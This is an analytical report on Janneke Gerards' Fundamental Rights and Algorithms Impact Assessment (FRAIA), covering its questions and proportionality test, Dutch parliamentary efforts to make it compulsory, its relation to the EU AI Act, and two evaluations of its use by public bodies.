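# Janneke Gerards' Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment in Dutch government and the EU AI Act

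## What the FRAIA is and how it works

The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA; in Dutch, IAMA) is a set of questions that a Dutch government body works through before it builds, buys or starts using an algorithm. Officials with different jobs discuss the questions, write down their answers and decide whether the algorithm's benefits justify its effects on people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. The algorithm may be a few hand-written rules or a system that learns from data.

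Janneke Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights law at Utrecht University, wrote the FRAIA for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations with Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis of the university's Data School, which studies the effects of technology on society. Version 1 came out in 2021, and the ministry published the 99-page English translation, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms*, in 2022. In February 2026, Gerards, Muis and colleagues published version 2, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, which brought the questions into line with the EU AI Act.

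Gerards described the FRAIA's origins in an interview with Viktorija Morozovaite (2025), *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment*. Around 2020, she said, Dutch authorities knew about data protection but were only starting to see the other rights at stake. Her example was SyRI, a government system for predicting social security fraud, which caused public controversy over discrimination. The ministry first asked her for an inventory of the rights that algorithms might affect. It then wanted a practical tool, because it saw public bodies adopting algorithms without fully knowing the risks.

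Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible* presents the tool as a way to help prevent a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities' algorithms led to racial profiling. EUobserver's *Computer says No* reports that one father, Roger Derikx, had to repay €68,000 in benefits to which he was entitled, and nobody told him why. The authorities took his car and, for years, 40 percent of his salary. In October 2021 Amnesty International responded to the scandal by calling for a binding human rights test.

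### Parts 1 to 3: why, what and how

Version 1 has 57 questions in four parts. Part 1, "Why?", has eight. The team describes the problem, explains why an algorithm is needed to solve it, and sets an objective for later evaluating the algorithm. The objective should be as specific as using automated text analysis to cut four full-time jobs next year; "protection of national security" is too vague on its own. The team then lists the public values that justify using the algorithm and those it may harm.

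Part 1 also rules out using an algorithm in two cases. The first is when the algorithm is likely to affect fundamental rights and no sufficiently clear law allows its use. The second is when the organisation cannot properly settle who is responsible for what. The FRAIA also calls for at least an outline of an exit strategy, because people who are far into a project may feel they can no longer stop it.

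Part 2, "What?", is the longest, with 23 questions, eight about data and security and fifteen about the algorithm itself. The data questions include where the data come from, whether they are good enough for the purpose, and what biases they contain. The FRAIA gives the example of a neural network that seemed to have learned to tell huskies from wolves but had actually learned to tell snow from grass in the background of the photographs.

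The fifteen questions about the algorithm cover its type, the alternatives, ownership (if an outside company built it), accuracy, and whether staff can explain how it works. Six of them concern accuracy. The FRAIA warns against trusting a single score, because a test for a fatal disease can be right 99 percent of the time and still miss people who have it.

The 19 questions of Part 3, "How?", cover what officials do with the algorithm's output. The FRAIA opens this part by asserting that an algorithm has no undesired effects in itself, and that these always come from its use, its context or the decisions people attach to it. This is a strong claim to make after 23 questions about data and design, but it explains why so much of Part 3 is about ordinary administration: which decisions follow from a score, whether there are enough qualified staff to review and adjust the algorithm, how it may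 affect citizens (including through stigmatisation and discrimination), what the public is told, and who audits the system. The team also considers whether the algorithm would still work elsewhere, for example in a neighbourhood whose population differs from the training data.

### Part 4: the fundamental rights test

Part 4 has seven questions, and the team repeats six of them for every right the algorithm might affect. The sequence is close to the one courts use to decide whether a state may restrict a right. The usual question about a legal basis is missing because the team has already answered it in Part 1.

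An invented example shows how the steps work. A municipality has 4,000 people on social assistance, and its inspectors can visit 200 of them a year. They now pick names at random and find a wrong payment in 10 of the 200 visits. A supplier offers a self-learning model that gives each recipient a risk score. In a one-year trial, inspectors visit the 200 people with the highest scores and find 30 wrong payments. However, people born abroad make up 30 percent of recipients but 60 percent of those visited in the trial, partly because one of the model's inputs is whether someone has taken a Dutch language course.

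The team begins by identifying the rights at stake. The FRAIA calls for every team to check at least equal treatment, data protection, and the rights to fair procedure and good administration. An annex lists many more rights in four clusters. In the municipality, the team would probably add respect for the home, since inspectors may want to enter. Gerards told Morozovaite that this inventory alone is a revelation to some civil servants, who think of privacy but overlook discrimination and procedure.

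The team then looks at the law that applies to each right. Sometimes a law regulates a right so completely that the team only has to apply that law and can skip the remaining steps for that right. The FRAIA puts the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in this category. The GDPR usually requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation uses an algorithm on personal data, so the municipality would deal with data protection in the DPIA. Equal treatment takes longer to assess. Language is not a protected ground in the way that race is, but selecting on it can put a disproportionate burden on people of foreign origin. That is indirect discrimination, which is unlawful unless the municipality can justify it, and justifying it involves roughly the same questions as the remaining steps.

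In the third step, the team decides how serious the interference is and marks it red for serious, yellow for medium or green for light. The choice depends on how close the algorithm comes to the core of the right, meaning the value that the right protects. The FRAIA gives the example of freedom of movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. A full lockdown with fines is serious, a partial one with a fine for breaking certain rules is medium, and a duty to report an event beforehand is light. The FRAIA concedes that no colour is objectively correct, and asks the team to explain its choice. Red seems right for the municipality, where people born abroad get twice as many visits as expected for their numbers. The colour determines how much evidence the team needs in the following steps and how good its reasons have to be.

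The fourth step covers the objectives, and the team can copy its answer from Part 1. Here the municipality wants to recover money and make better use of its inspectors' time.

Whether the algorithm achieves those aims is an empirical matter, and the FRAIA calls for a realistic forecast that includes the costs of development and auditing. The invented model triples the number of wrong payments found. It also leads to inspections of 170 people who have done nothing wrong, compared with 190 under random selection. One trial year might be enough evidence if the code is green, but the team should want much more if it is red.

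Sixth, the team looks for a milder way to reach the same goal. It could drop the algorithm and write clearer forms, or keep it and reduce the harm. Suppose the supplier removes the language course from the model. The inspectors now find 26 wrong payments instead of 30, and people born abroad make up 45 percent of visits instead of 60. The team has to take the altered model through the roadmap again to check that the interference is smaller. The FRAIA has no firm rule for an alternative that is slightly less effective but also less harmful, and recommends an open discussion. If the code is red or yellow and doubts about necessity remain, the FRAIA sees very good reason not to use the algorithm.

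The last step is to judge whether the algorithm's aim justifies the infringement. With the altered model, inspectors find 16 more wrong payments a year than with random selection, but they also visit 30 more people born abroad (90 visits instead of 60). The FRAIA says that nobody can draw up hard criteria for whether this is reasonable, only that a more serious infringement needs a more important aim.

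The seven steps come with a specimen answer for a fictitious algorithm that predicts social security fraud. The right to an effective remedy is rated green, and the algorithm passes on that point, because citizens can still challenge decisions. Indirect discrimination by national origin is rated red, and the algorithm fails, because even after mitigation the stigma for a protected group outweighs the benefits. A municipal team that reasoned the same way would reject the algorithm, or look for an alternative and start again. Another team could accept it on the same figures, and nothing in the seven steps would show that it had made a mistake.

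### Who takes part, and why they talk

The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations lists 16 roles in version 1. The project leader, a legal adviser and someone who knows the policy field take part throughout. Others, such as data scientists, security officers and communications staff, join for the questions that need them. The official or department that commissions the algorithm is mainly responsible for getting the assessment done. Utrecht University quotes Muis as saying that "really everyone involved needs to be at the table."

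The FRAIA recommends involving citizen panels and interest groups and calls public involvement desirable, but its role descriptions mark both groups with "possibly", so the municipality could answer all 57 questions without talking to any benefit recipients.

The ministry originally asked only for a fundamental rights test. Gerards told Morozovaite that a broader tool quickly turned out to be more useful, so she brought in the Data School, which had already built a discussion aid on data ethics. They ordered the questions to follow the way civil servants normally make policy, hoping the FRAIA would feel less like extra paperwork.

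Gerards' main argument for discussion is a comparison with judges, who deliberate and then have to give reasons for their judgment. Officials may likewise have a feeling that they want a certain algorithm, and that feeling may stop being convincing once they have to defend it to colleagues and write the defence down. She sees filling in the answers as only a small part of the exercise. Working as a team also means that a choice does not rest on one person's view, and if something goes wrong later, the organisation can trace where. Muis (2024), in the slides *FRAIA*, lists three results, none of them a certificate: an informed decision, a record of how the team reached it, and greater awareness of the ethical side.

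The team therefore largely assesses its own work. Version 1 has hard stops, and its flow chart counts the assessment as a success only if the answers are satisfactory and Part 4 comes out positive, but the team judges whether those conditions are met. The team can also leave the final balancing to politicians. Gerards said the process "does not guarantee a substantively good outcome", though she thinks it is the best available way to reach an outcome that most people can accept. She also mentioned practice tests with "quite positive" results, without giving figures, and wondered whether the method depends on the fairly open and non-hierarchical culture of Dutch government.

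Gerards also has doubts about making the FRAIA mandatory. The House of Representatives adopted a motion to do so in April 2022, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Lower House approves mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2022). Gerards suspects that the tool may work well because its users chose it, and that officials who have to complete it repeatedly could tire of it and come to treat it as a formality.

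### How it differs from a DPIA

Many government bodies already carry out DPIAs, but the FRAIA states that a DPIA cannot replace it, because a DPIA is mainly about the processing of personal data and a decision to use an algorithm involves much more. In the invented municipality, the DPIA would cover whether the supplier's model may use people's files and how the municipality protects them. The FRAIA team would also have to ask whether the model is any better than random selection, who answers for its mistakes, and whether it is fair that people born abroad get so many of the visits. An algorithm that uses no personal data may not need a DPIA, but it can still affect how the government treats people.

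A FRAIA does not replace a DPIA either. Where the law requires a DPIA, the organisation must complete it before processing any data, and must consult the data protection authority if serious risks remain. Version 1 of the FRAIA has no such consultation step for risks to other rights.

The FRAIA and the DPIA overlap a good deal, for instance on the purpose of the system, and the FRAIA encourages teams to copy answers from one to the other. Even so, Gerards acknowledged to Morozovaite that doing both "might be a real burden on organizations". The changes she would like to make include closer alignment with the DPIA and a quick scan, which would mean that public bodies needed the full FRAIA only for algorithms with a real impact on fundamental rights.

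## The motions to make the FRAIA compulsory, and how far it is used

The House of Representatives was less hesitant than Gerards about making the FRAIA compulsory. On 29 March 2022, Bouchallikh of the green party GroenLinks and Dekker-Abdulaziz of the liberal party D66 proposed a motion, which is a resolution that asks the government to act but is not law. In *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz* (2022), they asked the government to require a FRAIA before algorithms are used to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to require publication of the assessments where possible. Their only argument was that a compulsory assessment could help prevent misuse. The House adopted the motion on 5 April.

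Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz made no exception for simple software or local government, so the duty they requested would also have covered a municipality that uses five hand-written rules to pick benefit recipients for inspection. Some officials assumed that the duty was coming. In the summer of 2022, an employee of the province of South Holland told a colleague that they would have to prepare to use the FRAIA, in an email that the province later released under the freedom of information law.

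### How the duty became a recommendation

The Interior Ministry (Ministerie van BZK) was sympathetic at first. In its letter of 24 May 2022, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen listed the motion among the steps to prevent human rights violations and said that additional rules would follow. The Netherlands Court of Audit had recently examined nine algorithms at nine agencies and found shortcomings in six. It chose the algorithms by risk, so this proportion cannot be applied to the whole government, and the audit was not about the FRAIA.

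By February 2023 the Interior Ministry's support for a compulsory assessment was conditional. In *Reflectie op Notities van de Eerste Kamer over artificiële intelligentie* (Ministerie van BZK, 2023), it told the Senate that it found a duty desirable, but that the duty had to fit with those public bodies already had, such as the DPIA, and those the AI Act would bring. It also mentioned that the infrastructure ministry had its own AI impact assessment, with more emphasis on technical robustness. Until the text of the AI Act was final, the Interior Ministry would encourage human rights assessments and try to make them part of normal working routines.

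A month later, in a debate on 21 March 2023, the government made a firmer promise to Senator Veldhoen of GroenLinks-PvdA that public bodies would carry out human rights assessments of their AI, repeat them and publish them. The repetition was new, since the 2022 motion only concerned an assessment before use. Van Huffelen returned to this promise in Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), and added that public bodies might have to withhold all or part of an assessment in areas such as criminal investigation, defence and intelligence.

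The House had tried again in June 2023. In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) observed that public bodies still made little use of the FRAIA or of the Algorithm Register, the public website where they describe their algorithms. She asked the government to put every new high-risk algorithm in central government through a FRAIA and into the register, starting immediately. A large majority voted in favour, according to the IT news site Computable.

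This second motion was much narrower than the first, as it left out municipalities, existing algorithms and anything below high risk. Dekker-Abdulaziz also asked every ministry for a yearly progress report, but only on the register, so the House would not automatically learn how many FRAIAs the ministries had done.

Central government settled for an agreement, instead of a law, that its organisations would assess the human rights effects of new high-risk AI systems using the FRAIA or a comparable tool. The date of this agreement is a little unclear. Van Huffelen connected it to the 2023 motion, whereas E. van Marum, state secretary in 2025, dated it to 2022. If Van Marum is right, the agreement already existed when Dekker-Abdulaziz complained that hardly anyone used the FRAIA.

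In the spring of 2024, the Dutch government announced in written answers to senators, *Vragen n.a.v. rapportage algoritmerisico's Nederland van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, that it would make a human rights assessment compulsory for all newly developed high-risk AI and algorithms in government, ahead of the AI Act. But by 6 June, Van Huffelen was writing only about the agreement and about encouraging public bodies to carry out and publish assessments.

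Eighteen months later, the ministry was still encouraging public bodies to use the FRAIA. In Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), sent to the Senate on 18 December, Van Marum wrote that public bodies are responsible for judging how their algorithms affect fundamental rights. The ministry recommended the FRAIA through its Algorithm Framework, an online guide to the rules and safeguards for government algorithms. It was also exploring whether to make an assessment "more binding" for specific types of algorithm. It would first have to discuss this with other ministries, agencies and local authorities. Van Marum promised the Senate an answer by the end of 2026.

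The next relevant letter, Ministerie van BZK's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), dated 12 June, did not contain the promised decision on a firmer duty. In it, the new state secretary, Eric van der Burg, named the FRAIA as one of several tools that the ministry was developing further. The annex, Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, contains a promise to remind public bodies how important it is to do assessments, repeat them and publish them. The decision seems not to have come yet, as there was no public sign of it in early December 2026, a few weeks before the deadline.

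### A Dutch law now, or the AI Act first

The main reason for a national duty is that the AI Act does not cover every algorithm that can harm people. In 2024 the Dutch government told senators that relatively simple systems, which do not count as AI, can also endanger fundamental rights, for instance when they have direct legal consequences or influence how the government classifies someone. The register has a category for these systems, "impactful algorithms".

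The Algorithm Register includes, for example, a decision tree used by the IGJ, the Dutch healthcare inspectorate. New care providers fill in a form, and the decision tree applies fixed rules to help inspectors decide which to look at first. The inspectorate lists it as impactful, not as high-risk AI. A FRAIA could still cover it, since Gerards and colleagues intended version 2 for algorithmic systems without AI as well.

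In the letter, Van der Burg concedes that discrimination is an inherent risk of selecting files by risk, because the purpose is to treat some files differently from others. Research among public service agencies had found that they had taken first steps to test for bias but had not yet made this a fixed part of their work.

The delay to the AI Act's own fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is another argument for a national duty. When Van Marum wrote to the Senate, he expected the FRIA to become compulsory in August 2026. The date is now December 2027, as Monterie (2026) reported in *AP waarschuwt*. A Dutch duty meant to cover the period until then would therefore have 16 more months to cover.

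The case for waiting is mostly about duplicated work. A municipality with a high-risk system that uses personal data could end up doing a DPIA, a FRAIA and a FRIA, with many of the same questions in each. In June 2026 the ministry was still waiting for the EU's template for the FRIA. It was also building an online form for the FRAIA, which it wanted to combine with the DPIA and the EU template where possible. A law passed before the template and form were ready might soon need changing. Gerards' fear that a compulsory FRAIA would become a formality is another reason for caution, though waiting for the AI Act does not resolve it.

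The duplication argument is convincing for high-risk AI, where a European duty is coming anyway. It is much weaker for the inspectorate's decision tree, because the AI Act's FRIA covers only high-risk AI systems. A Dutch duty for impactful algorithms outside the AI Act would overlap with the DPIA at most. Van Marum's phrase "specific types" of algorithm leaves room for such a law, but the ministry has not proposed one.

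So far the ministry has preferred softer measures for these algorithms. In July 2026 Digital Government, the government's English-language news site on digitalisation, announced a technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for bias and discrimination. The ministry helped develop it specifically for those that the AI Act does not cover.

The Algorithm Register has a similar history. The Dutch government once promised to make algorithm registers compulsory for public bodies. The Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (9 September 2025) gives Van Marum's conclusion that the time was not right for a legal duty to register. He preferred to turn the Algorithm Framework into a standard that independent IT auditors can check. The leaders of a public body would then answer for the audit result to their elected council or other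 governing board, and then to the national supervisor. This could work without a new law, but it depends on public bodies knowing and using the framework.

### How often public bodies use the FRAIA

No reliable count of FRAIAs appears to have been published, either for the government as a whole or for municipalities and national agencies separately. In February 2023 the ministry told the Senate that public bodies were doing human rights assessments but that it had "no exact picture" of how many. The official pilots are the largest documented group. Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* reports pilots at 15 government organisations, while the government told senators about 18 pilots. Both figures could be right if some organisations ran more than one.

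The obvious place to look for the rest is the Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe their algorithms and can list impact assessments in a dedicated field. The ministry wants FRAIAs to appear in the register. In March 2024, Waalwijk became the hundredth organisation to publish there. The number of registered algorithms rose from 675 at the start of 2025 to 1,000 that July and 1,424 in April 2026.

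Nobody knows exactly how many algorithms are still missing from the register. In December 2024, Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* put the register's coverage at 2 percent after two years and called the promise of a complete register in 2025 unachievable. The number of entries has roughly doubled since then, but most algorithms would still be missing if that estimate was even close to correct.

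Ministries do have deadlines for registering the more important systems. In Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), dated 3 October, Van Marum confirmed that central government would register all its high-risk AI by the end of 2025 and aimed to add all known impactful algorithms by the end of 2026. The Ministerie van EZ, the economic affairs ministry, told the House that it would register new high-risk systems immediately, as requested in the 2023 motion. But a public body can register a system without doing a FRAIA.

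In mid-April 2026, three of the ten entries that public bodies had changed most recently mentioned a DPIA, none mentioned a FRAIA, and seven had an empty field for impact assessments. Several of the ten were for tools that looked harmless, such as a traffic model for bicycles, but the only one in the high-risk category, a system already in use that matches people with jobs, was among the seven. Its owner may have done an assessment without reporting it, and ten entries are too few to estimate a rate.

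A better sample comes from the central government audit service, which examined 37 entries by ten national organisations for the ministry. It found the impact assessment field empty in two thirds of them, or about 25, according to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026). The field is for any type of assessment, so the other 12 or so cannot all be counted as FRAIAs. Organisations almost always completed the administrative fields properly, but where they had to describe how they had weighed up the algorithm, they listed almost only advantages. Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

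Half of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they buy, and two called this a blind spot. This matters for municipalities too, because they often use software from outside suppliers.

In its second investigation, the audit service asked eight national organisations, including the tax authorities and the employee insurance agency UWV, about the Algorithm Framework. Six had barely known it beforehand, and the staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. The framework is the ministry's main channel for recommending the FRAIA. The recommendation is unlikely to have much effect if most of its intended readers have not seen it, although some may have heard of the FRAIA in other ways.

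There is less evidence about municipalities. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) used the freedom of information law to request impact assessments of algorithms from the ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Utrecht. All but two missed the legal deadline for a decision. The delays are weak evidence of how many assessments exist, but they do show that an assessment outside the register can be slow to obtain. In Rotterdam, at least, the FRAIA has enough of a place in the city's procedures that Gemeente Rotterdam gave it a separate section in an evaluation of how the city governs its algorithms.

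The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, is somewhat more positive about the public sector. It finds that the organisations most open about their algorithms are often public ones, and that smaller organisations fall behind because they have few people to spare for managing new technology. These findings fit the pattern of the pilots and the large cities, but the authority did not count FRAIAs either. It has called on the new cabinet to invest in the framework and the register.

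Individual FRAIAs are hard to find. In 2024 the government announced one for an experiment by the Open State Foundation, which wanted to train two existing AI models on data from the House of Representatives and have them debate each other. The Algorithm Register also has an entry for "Smart check", a tool that helped staff decide which applications for social assistance to investigate. The tool's owner reports a DPIA, a FRAIA and an ethical guide. The tool is no longer in use, but it is unclear from the entry's summary whether the FRAIA played a part in that.

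## What two evaluations found

Public bodies publish so few FRAIAs that outsiders mostly depend on two evaluations to learn how well the tool works. The Interior Ministry commissioned both evaluations, which concern version 1. For the first, facilitators led fifteen pilots and asked the participants what they thought. For the second, a consultancy read ten completed forms. The participants were generally pleased, but six of the ten forms had serious gaps.

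### Fifteen guided pilots

The ministry asked Utrecht University's Data School and Rijks ICT Gilde, a pool of technology specialists within the ministry, to guide public bodies through the FRAIA. These pilots took place between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities, Utrecht University (2024). They aimed to collect feedback and to get more organisations, especially municipalities, to use the tool.

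*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants for the pilots were hard to find. The ministry and the facilitators first invited only municipalities, but too few applied. They then opened the pilots to other organisations and still struggled to fill the places. Many organisations had not heard of the FRAIA, had no suitable algorithm or could not get their colleagues to support a review.

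Eight of the fifteen pilots took place in seven municipalities, two of them in The Hague. The other seven were at the Tax and Customs Administration, the Marechaussee (a military police force), the digital services agency Logius, the Education Inspectorate, two provinces and the Open State Foundation, which is not a government body. The foundation had not finished its pilot when the report came out in June 2024.

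The standard format was five hours of sessions, usually spread over two or three days. Rijks ICT Gilde normally set aside two hours for Part 1, two for Parts 2 and 3, and one for Part 4, the fundamental rights test. Parts 2 and 3 together have 42 questions, which left less than three minutes for each. The university divided the first three parts differently but also gave Part 4 one hour. A team that found four rights at stake would have had about 15 minutes for each.

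Five hours was enough for many teams, and some finished early, though they had to do much of the preparation beforehand. Others found it too short, particularly when they still had choices to make about the algorithm. Rijks ICT Gilde warned applicants that they would not complete a full, in-depth FRAIA during the pilot. The pilots are therefore better evidence of how people respond to an introduction to the FRAIA than of what a thorough assessment achieves.

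### Converted sceptics and common complaints

Straatman and colleagues write that participants who had doubted the FRAIA's usefulness were "always positively surprised afterwards". These participants liked hearing how colleagues in other jobs had made decisions about the algorithm, and said they better understood why fundamental rights were worth discussing. Giulia Bössenecker of Rijks ICT Gilde says in *FRAIA in Action*, a Government of the Netherlands interview about the pilots, that staff from different disciplines often knew little about each other's fields.

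In some pilots, the discussion also raised ethical objections serious enough that the team had to review the case with the people responsible, even though the algorithm did not infringe a fundamental right. This is the closest the pilots come to showing that a FRAIA can affect an algorithm, but Straatman and colleagues do not describe the cases or report what happened to the algorithms.

The most common complaints were about time. Participants struggled to bring everyone together, and some who came did not know why they were there. Groups ranged from three to twenty people. Outside developers found the sessions instructive, but several pointed out that they would have to charge the client for the extra hours.

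Participants also found some questions irrelevant or ambiguous, and many did not initially see how public values differed from fundamental rights. The vast majority of organisations thought doing both a FRAIA and a DPIA was redundant because many questions overlap. Several could not tell when an answer was good enough because the FRAIA has no guidelines for this.

Straatman and colleagues recommend groups of four to eight people, meeting in person, with a facilitator who has no stake in the algorithm. They suggest that the ministry or the association of municipalities set up a pool of trained facilitators, since a small municipality may do too few FRAIAs to justify training its own. They also want clearer questions, a version combined with the DPIA, and a way for municipalities that use the same algorithm to share their work.

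There are several reasons to discount the enthusiasm. The organisations volunteered, which Straatman and colleagues acknowledge may have skewed the feedback and made a very risky or controversial algorithm less likely to appear. Muis co-wrote both the FRAIA and the report on the pilots. Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)* advertises a training day for people who want to lead sessions. Straatman said in the interview that she would like the FRAIA to become a European standard, and she later co-wrote version 2.

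The participants gave feedback to the same two organisations that had led the sessions. The questionnaire asked what could have gone better and what the "nicest aspect" of the FRAIA was. The university did not, in principle, see the completed forms, so its favourable impression is based on the conversations, not on the quality of the written answers.

Another problem is that almost all the organisations chose an algorithm they had already developed or put into use for the pilots. Their teams could still check whether they had dealt with the risks, but it was late to ask whether they needed an algorithm at all.

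Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst (2025), in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, use the same fifteen pilots to advise practitioners on how to get the most out of the FRAIA and similar tools. They end by calling for an informal FRAIA community in which people can share practical advice. The article is peer-reviewed, but it does not independently confirm the first report, because it draws on the same sessions and its authors work at the Data School.

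### Ten completed forms

The second evaluation, by Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, is less favourable and more informative than the first. It assessed what organisations had written. The ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part. Five responded, submitting ten FRAIAs for algorithms ranging from simple decision trees to generative AI, and six privacy assessments, such as DPIAs. The ministry did not see the documents.

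With 57 questions in each FRAIA, the reviewers had 570 answers to rate. For each question, they listed the elements that an answer should contain. The first question, for instance, requires a description of the proposal, the reason for it and the problem the algorithm should solve. They rated an answer "complete" if it covered every element with reasoning a reader could follow, "sufficient" if it covered the main elements without clear support, and "incomplete" if it was missing, irrelevant or too vague. They used "other" mostly for answers they could not read, often because the text was cut off in a PDF.

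| Part of the FRAIA | Answers | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1: why | 80 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| Part 2: what | 230 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| Part 3: how | 190 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Part 4: fundamental rights | 70 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

These percentages imply that about 170 of the 570 answers, or three in ten, were incomplete. Four of the ten FRAIAs were of high quality, with full and reasoned answers to most questions. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

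The reviewers rated answers for completeness and had no means of checking whether they were true, so a team could get full marks for a well-argued but false claim that its data were unbiased. The reviewers were also fairly lenient. They gave credit for a thin FRAIA answer if the organisation had covered the point in its privacy assessment. They also rated almost all answers to the question of how open the organisation could be about the algorithm at least sufficient, although several teams wrote little more than "very open".

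Blijden and colleagues stress that the sample is too small and self-selected to support an estimate for Dutch government as a whole. Organisations that are confident in their FRAIAs may have been more willing to submit them, in which case the typical FRAIA is probably worse than these ten. The ten are also not independent of each other. The reviewers do not break down the results by organisation, to protect anonymity, so the four good ones could all come from one or two organisations. Bits of Freedom's information requests avoided some of this self-selection because they covered every assessment, whether or not the municipality thought it was good.

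Part 2 had the most gaps, but some are fairly harmless because its questions overlap, and teams often referred to an earlier answer or left the box empty. The answers about bias are more worrying. Some teams described the quality of their data, others listed the indicators in the model, and others discussed discrimination. Many seemed to assume that good data must also be unbiased and representative. The reviewers partly blame the FRAIA for not defining bias.

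Two of the most poorly answered questions in Part 1 are also the most important, because they cover the two grounds on which version 1 rules out an algorithm. Six of the ten FRAIAs had an incomplete answer on responsibilities, usually because the team did not explain what would happen after the algorithm was finished. Four had an incomplete answer on the legal basis. The organisations may have had good answers that they did not write down, but a reader could not tell from these forms whether the algorithms should have been ruled out on either ground.

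### Why Part 4 goes wrong

All the organisations found Part 4 the hardest. Teams were weakest on the necessity test, where they often examined no alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Some also argued that an algorithm was effective simply because it improved on the old way of working, without showing that it suited its purpose.

In the invented municipality that inspects benefit recipients, such a team might write only that risk scores find more wrong payments than random visits, without considering clearer forms or a model that leaves out the language course. It would then have no good basis for the final balancing, since a milder option might have achieved nearly as much.

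Mistakes in Part 1 also carry over into later parts. In three of the ten FRAIAs, the reviewers could not work out what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. Unless the problem is clear, nobody can judge whether the algorithm is necessary or proportionate, however well they understand human rights law.

A second weakness is that teams tended to describe effects from the organisation's point of view. Part 4 is about effects on citizens, but the discussion easily shifted to benefits for the organisation or to rights that the algorithm might promote. Organisations were still working out how to involve the people affected, although the first evaluation's list of pilot attendees includes "citizen" among dozens of job titles.

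Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford advice from an outside specialist. They could hire someone to lead the sessions, and three of the five did, but these people helped mainly with the process. The reviewers found no consistent link between the amount of guidance and the quality of the answers. This qualifies the first evaluation's emphasis on good facilitation, because a facilitator can keep a discussion moving without knowing what makes a proportionality argument sound.

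The privacy assessments suggest that weak FRAIAs stem more from lack of expertise than from general carelessness. All six privacy assessments were reasonable to excellent, and an organisation could complete one thoroughly yet rush its FRAIA. Organisations have had longer to learn data protection law, and they can consult guidance from the Dutch and European data protection authorities. They have little comparable guidance for weighing other rights.

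Blijden and colleagues therefore recommend guidelines and model answers, preferably for specific fields such as fraud detection and education. They also recommend a shorter FRAIA with more emphasis on Part 4. The four good FRAIAs show that the existing questions can work. They link each right to specific legal provisions, use empirical evidence of effectiveness, and discuss non-technological alternatives.

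### Good discussions, poor forms

Although Blijden and colleagues found six FRAIAs weak, they argue that a poorly completed form can follow a useful discussion, and that the FRAIA succeeded in starting an ethical conversation at every organisation. They base this on interviews with the five organisations that supplied FRAIAs, one of which responded in writing, and with a sixth that had done one but did not supply it.

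The interviews are decent evidence that the conversations took place and that staff valued them. Interviewees said their organisations had barely discussed these issues before the FRAIA. Two organisations had vacancies for a data ethicist. These are more persuasive than praise because hiring costs money, although the approaching AI Act could also explain them.

The reviewers also say at one point that people in these conversations carefully weighed different perspectives, which is harder to support. The reviewers did not attend the sessions, and the interviewees were assessing their own organisations' work. The interviews also contain evidence against the claim. Organisations said that the mixed group worked reasonably well for the earlier parts but was less useful in Part 4, the fundamental rights test, because people quickly began to argue from their own position. The argument that the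 discussion was better than the form is therefore weakest for that part.

It is unclear whether the discussions affected any decisions. The interviewers asked whether an organisation had ever done a FRAIA and concluded that it could not use the algorithm, but their report does not include an answer. According to the report, some organisations had not settled who the completed document was for or how to use its findings in decisions.

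Even an excellent discussion does not make up for a poorly completed form. Gerards' case for the FRAIA rests partly on officials having to write down their reasons, and a few keywords hardly count as reasons. An auditor, council member or citizen who missed the discussion has only the form to judge by. Conversely, Blijden and colleagues point out that one or two specialists can produce an impressive form in an organisation where hardly anyone else has thought about the issues.

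### The box-ticking objection

Straatman and colleagues discuss a wider concern that arose from the pilot participants' uncertainty about what counts as a sufficient answer. If an organisation must complete a FRAIA before it can use an algorithm, staff may write whatever gets the algorithm approved. They reply that the FRAIA is meant to support discussion, not to certify anything. A negative conclusion is a reason to change or stop the algorithm, but a positive one does not automatically mean the organisation should go ahead.

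This is a sensible description of how to use the FRAIA, but it leaves out what would stop people from using it badly. It also conflicts with the House of Representatives' 2022 motion, which called for a compulsory assessment that the public could read where possible. Straatman and colleagues write that the FRAIA must not "feel like a required element" and is insufficient as a tool for accountability. They conclude that it needs more explanation and adjustment before it can serve as the mandatory assessment politicians want.

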